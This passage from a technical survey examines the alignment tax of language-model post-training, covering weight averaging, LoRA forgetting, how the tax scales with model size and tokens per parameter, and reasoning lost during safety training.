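Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, worked mainly with OpenLLaMA-3B, an open 3-billion-parameter model pretrained on 1.2 trillion tokens (400 per parameter). They first fine-tuned it on chatbot conversations and used the result as θ_before, so their figures cover only what the model lost in preference training, not what it lost in the earlier supervised fine-tuning.

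The preference training used rejection sampling fine-tuning. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model trained on human preferences picked the best answer to each prompt, and the model was trained on those answers. As the reward rose over successive rounds, scores for reading comprehension and French-to-English translation kept falling, while common sense scores rose at first and then fell.

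Lin and colleagues compared averaging with five other methods:

- stopping preference training early
- penalising the distance from the original weights
- low-rank updates
- distillation, which penalises changes in the model's predictions
- a moving average of the weights during training

Varying a method's strength traces a curve of reward against general ability, and a higher curve means that the model keeps more ability at the same reward. Every method reduced both the alignment tax and the reward. Averaging had a higher curve than nearly all the other methods. Replaying pretraining data beat averaging on reading comprehension but not on common sense or translation, even with four times as much replayed data as preference data.

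The results also held for two other preference algorithms, direct preference optimization and proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm used for early chat models. PPO normally includes a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions, but raising that penalty reduced forgetting much less efficiently than averaging did.

### A different ratio for each group of layers

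Lin and colleagues then divided the model's 26 layers into three groups and averaged one group at a time. Averaging only the first eight layers improved both the reward and the scores on general benchmarks. This result contradicts the quadratic picture, in which the averaged model can never beat either original on that original's own task.

Their explanation is that the two models rely on partly different features for the same job, so a mixture is less likely to fail than either model alone. The first layers gain the most from mixing because they represent words, which both tasks need. The supporting theorem covers a simple classifier with one layer of features, not a deep language model.

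They turned this into a method called heterogeneous model averaging, which works as follows:

1. Run preference training as usual.
2. Generate answers with the post-trained model and keep about 2,000 with high rewards.
3. Give each of the three groups of layers its own ratio, with their mean fixed at a. For a mean of 0.2, the ratios might be 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.
4. Adjust the three ratios so that the averaged model assigns the highest possible probability to the saved answers.

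The method needs no data for the abilities it is meant to protect. Using six or nine groups instead of three raised the reward but worsened reading comprehension, probably because the extra ratios overfitted to the reward. Anyone reproducing the method should check the scaling, because the formula in the paper's appendix makes the ratios sum to *a* instead of averaging *a*.

Lin and colleagues also tried the method on two released 7-billion-parameter chat models, with a mean ratio of 0.2. The win rate is the AlpacaEval score against GPT-4.

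| Model | Win rate | Reading comprehension | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β, released | 8.1 | 37.5 | 66.3 | 36.6 |
| Zephyr-7B-β, averaged | 9.3 | 38.9 | 66.6 | 37.2 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma, released | 11.3 | 41.2 | 66.3 | 38.1 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma, averaged | 11.5 | 42.5 | 66.4 | 38.7 |

All eight scores improved, but only slightly. Lin and colleagues generally recommend a ratio of 0.2 and report that it reduces the tax without hurting alignment. By their formula, this means 20% post-trained weights, which would keep only 36% of the alignment gain in the quadratic picture. The result would be much less surprising if 0.2 were the share of the original weights, since that would keep 96%. Developers should therefore test both 20% and 80% post-trained weights before relying on the recommendation.

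### Merging released base and chat models

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, averaged the base and chat versions of Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Averaging with the base model partly undoes all the post-training, including supervised fine-tuning. The researchers mostly interpolated along an arc, but straight-line averaging gave similar results.

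A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. In these experiments, post-training had mixed effects on accuracy but always made calibration worse. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Gemma-3-12B's accuracy fell from 42.4% to 39.8%, while the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.02 to 0.53.

Some averaged models scored higher than both the base model and the chat model they combined. With 70% chat weights, Llama-3.1-8B scored 33.0% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 31.5% for the base model and 29.1% for the chat model. GPQA has only a few hundred questions, so a gap of 1.5 points could be chance. The gains on MMLU-Pro were more convincing, at over 4 points above the chat model for Gemma 3 with 12 and 27 billion parameters. But these are the best results from several ratios, so a developer who chose a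 ratio in advance could expect somewhat smaller gains. An even split worked well as a default across the benchmarks.

Averaging helped small models least. The gains were marginal for the smallest Gemma models, and their scores also fluctuated with the ratio, which made it harder to choose one. Extrapolating past the chat model (a > 1) badly damaged performance.

Other work on merging addresses different conflicts. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) merges models that are already aligned to balance helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, so the conflict is between alignment goals rather than between alignment and pretrained knowledge. *AlignMerge* (2025) penalises a merged model for moving away from an aligned one in the weight directions that matter most for alignment.

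### How low-rank updates work

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

In practice a constant also scales the product. If W is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is the rank. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row. If B is (1, 2) and A is (3, 4), the rows of their product are (3, 4) and (6, 8), so the second row is twice the first. A rank-1 update can therefore change the layer's output in only one direction, and a rank-16 update can change it in 16.

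For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning trains about 16.8 million weights (4,096 × 4,096). A rank-16 adapter trains about 131,000 ((4,096 + 4,096) × 16), or 0.8% as many. A rank-256 adapter trains about 2.1 million, or 12.5% as many.

LoRA limits the directions in which the weights can move, but a low-rank change can still be large because LoRA does not limit the size of the entries in B and A. Averaging limits how far the weights move.

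### What LoRA learns and what it forgets

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256 with full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B, after searching for a good learning rate for each method. They measured learning with GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. They measured retained ability by the average score on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge.

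In one set of experiments, they continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. The table shows the percentage scores at 20 billion tokens.

| Method | HumanEval, after code | General tests, after code | GSM8K, after mathematics | General tests, after mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 16.2 | 63.5 | 15.8 | 63.7 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 19.6 | 62.6 | 16.3 | 62.7 |
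| LoRA, rank 256 | 22.4 | 61.7 | 20.2 | 61.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 26.3 | 54.5 | 29.3 | 61.8 |

On code, higher-rank adapters learned more and forgot more, and full fine-tuning learned and forgot the most. On mathematics, full fine-tuning learned far more than the rank-256 adapter without forgetting more. The rank-16 adapter forgot the least on mathematics, but it learned little, scoring barely above the base model's 14.5% on GSM8K.

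Instruction tuning used much smaller datasets, with 73 million tokens for programming and 103 million for mathematics. For programming, a rank-256 adapter reached 49.8% on HumanEval after four passes through the data and scored 63.1% on the general tests. Full fine-tuning took eight passes to reach 49.7%, when its general score was 44.6%. For mathematics, full fine-tuning scored 64.1% on GSM8K and the rank-256 adapter 62.5% when both scored 59.9% on the general tests.

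The experiment closest to ordinary post-training used Tülu-v2-mix, a broad mixture of conversations, mathematics, science and code. GPT-4 judged even rank-16 adapters to match full fine-tuning in conversation quality. All the models forgot little. Full fine-tuning was at its best after two passes over the data, when it had forgotten less than LoRA. It had forgotten the most only after six passes.

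### When an adapter has enough capacity

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that LoRA matches full fine-tuning as long as the adapter can hold the information in the training data. Its experiments trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models for one epoch on instruction and reasoning datasets, at ranks from 1 to 512. High-rank adapters learned as fast as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters kept pace at first but then slowed, and the lower the rank, the sooner they slowed.

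Thinking Machines compares the amount of data with an adapter's capacity, using the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured. For Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-256 adapter on all layers has about 700 million parameters, so it could hold about 1.4 billion bits. Instruction data has a loss of roughly 1 bit per token, below the 3 bits assumed earlier for fine-tuning data, so the adapter could memorise about 1.4 billion tokens, and a rank-16 adapter about 88 million.

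This explains why even rank 256 fell short in continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens, but it explains the programming results less well. A rank-64 adapter should have had several times the capacity needed for 73 million tokens, but it reached only 41.7% on HumanEval after four passes, against 49.8% at rank 256. Capacity is measured after very long training and doesn't show how quickly an adapter learns. Thinking Machines also says it can't yet make accurate forecasts from these estimates.

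Reinforcement learning needs far less capacity. In the algorithms the article tested, a model gets a single score for each answer, and that score carries about 1 bit however long the answer is. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each therefore supplies about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters. Rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning on these problems.

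The article measured loss and reward but not forgetting, and loss can make an adapter look better than it is. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) trained models to follow multi-step procedures in conversation. A rank-32 adapter reached a lower loss on new conversations than full fine-tuning (0.81 against 0.89) but followed the procedures less well.

### Do these methods only trade alignment for retention?

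Any method that limits how far the weights move may reduce forgetting simply because the model learns less, so a fair test compares methods at the same score on the new task.

By that test, LoRA's advantage depends on the dataset. In continued pretraining on code, full fine-tuning scored 21.8% on HumanEval and 59.9% on the general tests after 4 billion tokens. The rank-256 adapter scored 22.4% and 61.7%, but needed 20 billion tokens. On mathematics, full fine-tuning after 4 billion tokens beat every rank-256 result on GSM8K and kept more general ability than the adapters with the closest GSM8K scores. Biderman and colleagues likewise conclude that LoRA offers the better trade-off for code and full fine-tuning for mathematics.

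Other comparisons are also mixed. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less even when both methods fitted the new task equally well, but forgot more at high learning rates. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) reported that a rank-8 adapter lost much more than full fine-tuning on two programming benchmarks. Plain LoRA also forgot substantially in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025). Penalizing changes to the adapter recovered about 4 points, but a strong penalty slowed learning.

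The objection is weaker against averaging. If both bowls in the quadratic picture were equally steep in every direction, early stopping would follow the same straight line as averaging and do just as well. Lin and colleagues found that early stopping did worse, so averaging does more than limit how far the weights move. Averaged models that outperform both of the models they combine are even harder to explain as a trade-off, although Hu and colleagues offer no theory of why they occur.

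Averaging undoes some safety training. Hu and colleagues found that toxicity rose as the averaged models moved closer to the base model, though none was less safe than the base model. Accuracy scores don't measure this, so a developer who chose the averaging ratio only by benchmark scores could weaken refusals without noticing.

### What to expect from heavily overtrained models

No published study appears to have tested either method on successive pretraining checkpoints of one language model. Llama-2-7B and OpenLLaMA-3B were trained on far fewer tokens per parameter than OLMo-1B had been when it declined. Two of the models in Hu and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 3 1B, come close to that ratio. But testing only the final checkpoint of each model can't show whether averaging helps more or less as pretraining continues.

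The fragility results do suggest an answer, though what follows is inference and not an experimental finding. Springer and colleagues found that smaller weight changes do less damage at every pretraining budget. Call the full forgetting F and the full alignment gain G, both measured in loss and counted equally. Averaging leaves a combined loss of

F·a² + G·(1 − a)²

which is lowest at a = G/(F + G). As a model becomes more fragile, F rises and the best share of post-trained weights falls.

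| Forgetting compared with gain | Best a | Combined loss with full post-training | Combined loss with the best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| F = 0.25G | 0.8 | 0.25G | 0.2G |
| F = G | 0.5 | G | 0.5G |
| F = 4G | 0.2 | 4G | 0.8G |

Without post-training, the combined loss is G. Full post-training does net harm once F exceeds G, but the best average never does. Averaging should therefore delay or remove the inflection point, but the benefit of post-training still shrinks as the model becomes more fragile. In the last row, the averaged model keeps only 36% of the alignment gain.

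This calculation relies on the quadratic approximation, which is least accurate for heavily overtrained models. Kwok and colleagues also found higher loss barriers between fine-tuned copies of later checkpoints than of earlier ones. If such barriers also form between a model's original and post-trained weights, averaging the two would work less well after more pretraining.

The prediction for LoRA is weaker because an adapter can still make large changes in sharp directions, and developers usually train adapters at about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning. Better-pretrained models may also learn more slowly through low-rank updates, as Nwemadji and colleagues found in theory and in small image models. An adapter could therefore preserve an overtrained model's general ability but still leave it worse at following instructions.

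## Comparing the alignment tax across model sizes

Most tests of averaging and low-rank updates used only a few model sizes. The belief that the alignment tax falls mainly on small models comes from earlier work at Anthropic, which built one family of models at seven sizes and measured how alignment affected each size.

### The first measurements used a prompt

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, pretrained models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times the size of the one before. They began with a simple way to get helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, which was a prompt containing 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant answered politely and accurately.

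The tax was measured by running the same tests with and without the prompt. On two programming tests, HumanEval and QuixBugs, the prompt made the smaller models significantly worse and the 13B and 52B models better. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered scores at every size, with no clear trend. Changes in text formatting affected these scores much more than the prompt did.

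A prompt doesn't change the weights, so fragility can't explain why the small models did worse on programming. Askell and colleagues suggest that the prompt confused them. They also fine-tuned models to behave as if the prompt were present, a method called context distillation. This changes the weights, but its tax on LAMBADA was also small and showed no clear trend with size.

### Reinforcement learning on the same seven sizes

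Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to models of the same seven sizes. Anthropic-HH, the dataset used in the OLMo-1B experiments, comes from the human comparisons they collected. They averaged each model's accuracy over seven general tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag and TriviaQA.

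When the models saw no worked examples, those with fewer than about 10 billion parameters scored worse on average after RLHF. The 13B and 52B models scored better, an improvement that Bai and colleagues call an alignment bonus. HumanEval scores followed the same pattern for models that had first trained on Python code, but RLHF didn't help the large models on TriviaQA. Bai and colleagues concluded that there is essentially no alignment tax for large models, and warned that studies of small models alone could mislead.

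When the prompt included worked examples, the large models scored about the same as before RLHF. A pretrained model may fail a question without examples because it doesn't recognise the task, so the large models' gains without examples probably came more from a better grasp of requests than from new knowledge.

RLHF models look worse on loss than on test scores. On answers from the programming site Stack Overflow, they had a higher loss than a comparison model without RLHF, which Bai and colleagues attribute to RLHF optimising for something other than predicting text. The small-model experiments on overtraining used perplexity, which is based on loss, so by that measure even large models may show an alignment tax.

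Several choices also put the small models at a disadvantage:

- Nearly all the preference data came from conversations with 52B models. The scoring model had therefore seen few answers like those a small model writes.
- Reinforcement learning was less stable in small models. Bai and colleagues couldn't get a stable run for their 3B code model and left it out.
- The multiple-choice tests listed the possible answers in the prompt, a format that tended to raise large models' scores and lower small ones'.
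- The fine-tuning learning rate was 1% of the pretraining rate, which may have suited some sizes better than others.

In the same work, scoring models learned from both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, which often conflict. Giving harmlessness ten times the weight lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% at 13 million parameters and by 1.5% at 52 billion. These drops reflect a conflict between two alignment goals, not a loss of general ability.

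### Newer model families

Recent comparisons don't reproduce the 2022 pattern. *CapTrack* (2026) measured forgetting after instruction tuning, direct preference optimization and both in sequence, then grouped the models as small, medium or large. For most abilities, forgetting didn't consistently rise or fall with model size. The clearest exception was citation-related behaviour, where smaller models lost more.

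*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) found nearly the reverse of the 2022 result on mathematics. Post-training greatly helped small models on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but slightly hurt several of the largest models on the easier GSM8K.

| Model | Test | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3B | MATH-500 | 29.0% | 67.2% |
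| SmolLM, 3B | MATH-500 | 72.0% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3, 70B | GSM8K | 95.4% | 91.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GSM8K | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Kimi K2 | GSM8K | 97.9% | 95.8% |

*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar split. Models of 3 to 4 billion parameters learned to solve more tasks than they lost the ability to solve, because post-training taught them basic skills such as formatting tool calls correctly. The largest models lost more tasks than they gained. Given enough attempts at each task, the largest base models solved more tasks at least once than their post-trained versions, which were more consistent. Bai and colleagues had found no such reversal on HumanEval, where their 52B model with RLHF stayed ahead of the version without it, even when both had up to 100 attempts.

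These results don't show that small models are robust. Developers now use post-training to teach mathematics and coding as well as conversational behavior, so a before-and-after score combines gains in new skills with losses in old ones. A 3B model that gains 38 points on mathematics could still have forgotten a good deal in other areas.

### Reasoning lost in safety training

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Developers usually teach this after pretraining, and this training can weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Further safety training can restore the refusals, but it may damage the reasoning. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured that damage in three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models built on the same Qwen model.

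Each model was fine-tuned for five passes over 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs harmful questions with a short, fixed line of thought and a refusal, while SafeChain contains long chains of reasoning. In s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal cut the share of harmful answers from 60.4% to 0.8%, and SafeChain cut it to 30.8%. Average accuracy on three reasoning tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5% with DirectRefusal and to 56.3% with SafeChain. The original Qwen model scored 40.8% before reasoning training, so DirectRefusal more than erased the gain from that training.

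Huang and colleagues describe the trade-off as seemingly unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but later results suggest otherwise. *STAR-1* (2025) also used about 1,000 examples but hardly changed the reasoning scores. *ThinkSafe* (2026) trained models on safe answers they had generated themselves, and Qwen3-32B's average reasoning score rose slightly while its harmfulness score fell from 19.7 to 5.6. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning improved both safety and reasoning in models of up to 8 billion parameters.

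| Starting model | Safety data | Reasoning tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | Average of three | 63.4 | 32.5 |
| s1.1-32B | SafeChain | Average of three | 63.4 | 56.3 |
| Qwen 32B trained on DeepSeek-R1 answers | DirectRefusal | GPQA | 55.6 | 40.4 |
| Qwen 32B trained on DeepSeek-R1 answers | SafeChain | GPQA | 55.6 | 54.5 |
| Qwen 32B trained on DeepSeek-R1 answers | STAR-1 | Average of five | 74.8 | 76.1 |
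| Qwen 14B trained on DeepSeek-R1 answers | STAR-1 | Average of five | 70.2 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | ThinkSafe | Average of four | 82.7 | 82.9 |

The three rows for the 32B model trained on DeepSeek-R1 answers are the most useful because parameter count, pretraining tokens and stored knowledge are the same in all three. The change still ranges from a loss of 15 points to a gain of about 1. The rows aren't strictly comparable because the tests differ, but the two GPQA rows alone are 14 points apart. The STAR-1 results at 14B and 32B differ by less than 3 points, so at these sizes the choice of safety data matters far more than the parameter count.

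### Why existing comparisons can't separate size from ratio

As with Llama 2, the sizes in a family are usually trained on the same number of tokens, so doubling the parameters halves the tokens per parameter. The table shows this for the Anthropic models and for two open families. Askell and colleagues report 400 billion pretraining tokens for all seven sizes. The Pythia rows use 206 billion tokens, the amount the models see before the text starts to repeat. The OLMo 2 7B row uses the last checkpoint that Springer and colleagues list.

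| Family | Parameters (N) | Pretraining tokens (D) | D/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13M | 400B | 30,800 |
| Anthropic | 42M | 400B | 9,500 |
| Anthropic | 197M | 400B | 2,030 |
| Anthropic | 810M | 400B | 490 |
| Anthropic | 2.7B | 400B | 148 |
| Anthropic | 13B | 400B | 31 |
| Anthropic | 52B | 400B | 8 |
| Pythia | 160M | 206B | 1,290 |
| Pythia | 1.4B | 206B | 147 |
| Pythia | 12B | 206B | 17 |
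| OLMo 2 | 1.5B | 4.0T | 2,700 |
| OLMo 2 | 7B | 3.9T | 560 |

The two Anthropic models that improved after RLHF had 31 and 8 tokens per parameter, close to or below the compute-optimal ratio of 20. The sizes that showed an alignment tax had 148 or more. The results therefore also fit the claim that models trained far past the compute-optimal ratio show an alignment tax. Bai and colleagues described the finding in terms of model size in 2022, before the overtraining studies appeared.

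The Anthropic parameter counts exclude the embeddings, which matters most for the smallest models. If the 13M model uses one embedding table for both input and output, that table adds about 34 million parameters (65,536 tokens × 512 dimensions), and the model's ratio falls to about 8,600, but the order of the models doesn't change.

### A formula that would separate them

Suppose the tax follows a power law:

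tax = C · D^a · N^(−b)

The alignment tax can be modeled as C · D^a / N^b, where D is the number of pretraining tokens and N is the number of parameters. C depends on the post-training recipe, a measures how fast the tax grows with tokens, and b measures how fast it shrinks with parameters. If only size matters, a is 0. If only the ratio of tokens to parameters matters, a equals b, and the formula becomes C · (D/N)^a. If a and b are positive but unequal, the tax depends on both size and tokens, and the ratio alone isn't enough to predict it.

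Taking logarithms gives

log tax = log C + a · log D − b · log N.

When every model in a family sees the same D, the first two terms are constant, so a plot of the tax against size has a slope of −b and a becomes part of the constant. Measuring b more precisely doesn't test the ratio explanation, which allows any positive b as long as a equals b. A family in which D grows in proportion to N would test it, because the slope would be a − b, which is zero if only the ratio matters.

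The smallest experiment that can distinguish the explanations uses two model sizes and two token budgets. Suppose a 1-billion-parameter (1B) model has an alignment tax of 2 points after 1 trillion pretraining tokens, and let b be 1 in both power laws. For the saturation explanation, suppose also that each trillion tokens of new text contains 1 billion bits of learnable facts, that a model holds 2 bits per parameter, and that the tax is proportional to how full the model is. After 1 trillion tokens, the 1B model is then half full and the 4B model is one-eighth full. The table gives the predicted tax in points.

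| Model and budget | D/N | Size only (a = 0) | Ratio only (a = b) | Saturation, extra text is new | Saturation, extra text repeats known facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 1T tokens | 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4B, 1T tokens | 250 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1B, 4T tokens | 4,000 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 4B, 4T tokens | 1,000 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

All the explanations predict the same taxes in the first two rows, the comparison that the Anthropic family provides. Their predictions differ when the 1B model gets four times as much text. If only size matters, its tax stays at 2 points. If only the ratio matters, the tax rises to 8 points, whether or not the extra text is new. If saturation matters, the tax rises to 4 points and stops there because the model can't store any more, but it doesn't rise at all if the extra text contains nothing new.

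The experiment needs a version with new text as well as one with repeated text, because repeated text should produce no change whether saturation or size is the cause. The repeated text must contain only facts that the model already knows perfectly, such as artificial facts it can recite. Models need many exposures to learn a fact, as the experiments with invented biographies showed, so a second pass through ordinary web text would keep adding knowledge to the weights.

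Estimating a requires precise measurements of the tax. Suppose the tax rises from 2 to 3 points when D quadruples, with an error of half a point on each figure. The estimate of a is log(3/2) ÷ log 4, or 0.29, but with those errors it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.61. A wider range of budgets or several runs per cell would narrow that interval.

A power law also can't produce a negative tax, so it can't describe the bonuses that Bai and colleagues found. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance and counts any improvement as zero tax, which removes the negative values but also discards the size of the improvement. The rise in loss on general text is a better quantity to fit because it is usually positive after fine-tuning.

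### What existing results say about a and b

No published study seems to have varied N and D independently and then applied preference training. The closest is Springer and colleagues' small-model experiment, which tested only supervised fine-tuning and random noise. Damage to the 30M models rose with the token budget, so a is above zero for those modifications, but the experiment gives no estimate of either exponent. The contrast between OLMo-1B and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model fits any of the explanations.

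Two other results hint at the relative size of the exponents. In the quantization formulas, a is larger than b. For loss of plasticity, the fitted exponent of 0.827 would equal b/a if the decline began at a fixed level of tax. But the decline begins when a model becomes slower to learn, which doesn't measure how much it forgets, so the analogy is loose.

*ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes applying RLHF to models of 6 and 32 billion parameters. The two sizes might have provided another comparison, but the training included a loss on earlier supervised examples to limit changes in ability. Such measures are common in production systems and make the tax hard to detect.

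### The amount of post-training per parameter

The formula above omits the number of post-training tokens per parameter, which also changes with model size. Researchers usually fine-tune every size on the same dataset, so a small model gets more tokens per parameter than a large one. In the experiments of Li, Gai and colleagues, the 30M model got 0.67 tokens per parameter and the 600M model got 0.03.

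*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) suggests that the speed of forgetting depends on the number of later training tokens per parameter. The experiment inserted benchmark questions partway through the pretraining of OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, then tracked how quickly further training weakened their effect. The two forgetting curves lined up when OLMo-7B, which has 5.9 times as many parameters, had seen 5.9 times as many further tokens. However, the experiment tested continued pretraining rather than alignment, and the inserted questions were a small, recent addition, unlike the broad knowledge that alignment might damage.

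*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) also found more forgetting in smaller models and with larger fine-tuning sets, and attributed it to a lack of capacity. The sets ranged from 300,000 to 30 million tokens, with 1% pretraining data mixed in.

To allow for this, the formula needs another factor, T^c, where T is the number of post-training tokens. If T is the same for every model, its effect is part of the constant, and a tax that depends on T/N looks like one that depends only on size. A result of a = 0 in the two-by-two design would therefore not prove that parameter count itself protects a model. Repeating the design with post-training data scaled to model size would distinguish the two cases.

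Models trained on the same data don't necessarily learn the same amount from it. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024) found that forgetting increases linearly as fine-tuning loss falls, largely regardless of the number of parameters trained. If a large model and a small one reach different losses on the same data, part of the gap in their alignment tax comes from how much each one learned.

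### Other differences between sizes

Pretraining data quality can vary with model size, especially when a comparison combines several model families. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) claims that better training data removed the alignment tax between generations of similarly sized Qwen models, and that data curation is worth a tenfold increase in size for Microsoft's Phi models. This is weak evidence about the tax as defined here, because the paper measures how attention heads work together rather than how much ability post-training removes. It still points to a problem with pooling families, since a small model trained on filtered text and a large one trained on ordinary web pages differ in more than N and D.

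Learning rates need separate tuning at each model size. If one rule gives the small models relatively large updates, those updates will make them forget more. Tuning each model for the new task avoids an arbitrary rule, but the weight changes may then differ in magnitude, as with the OLMo-1B checkpoints.

Test scores also have floors and ceilings. A 13M model that guesses on a four-option test scores about 25% before and after post-training, so its measured tax is about zero however much it has forgotten. Near the ceiling, the comparison depends on whether the tax is measured in points lost or in the relative rise in error rate. Kimi K2's score on GSM8K fell from 97.9% to 95.8%, which doubled its error rate from 2.1% to 4.2%. A small model that fell from 60% to 55% would lose more than twice as many points, but its error rate would rise by only an eighth.
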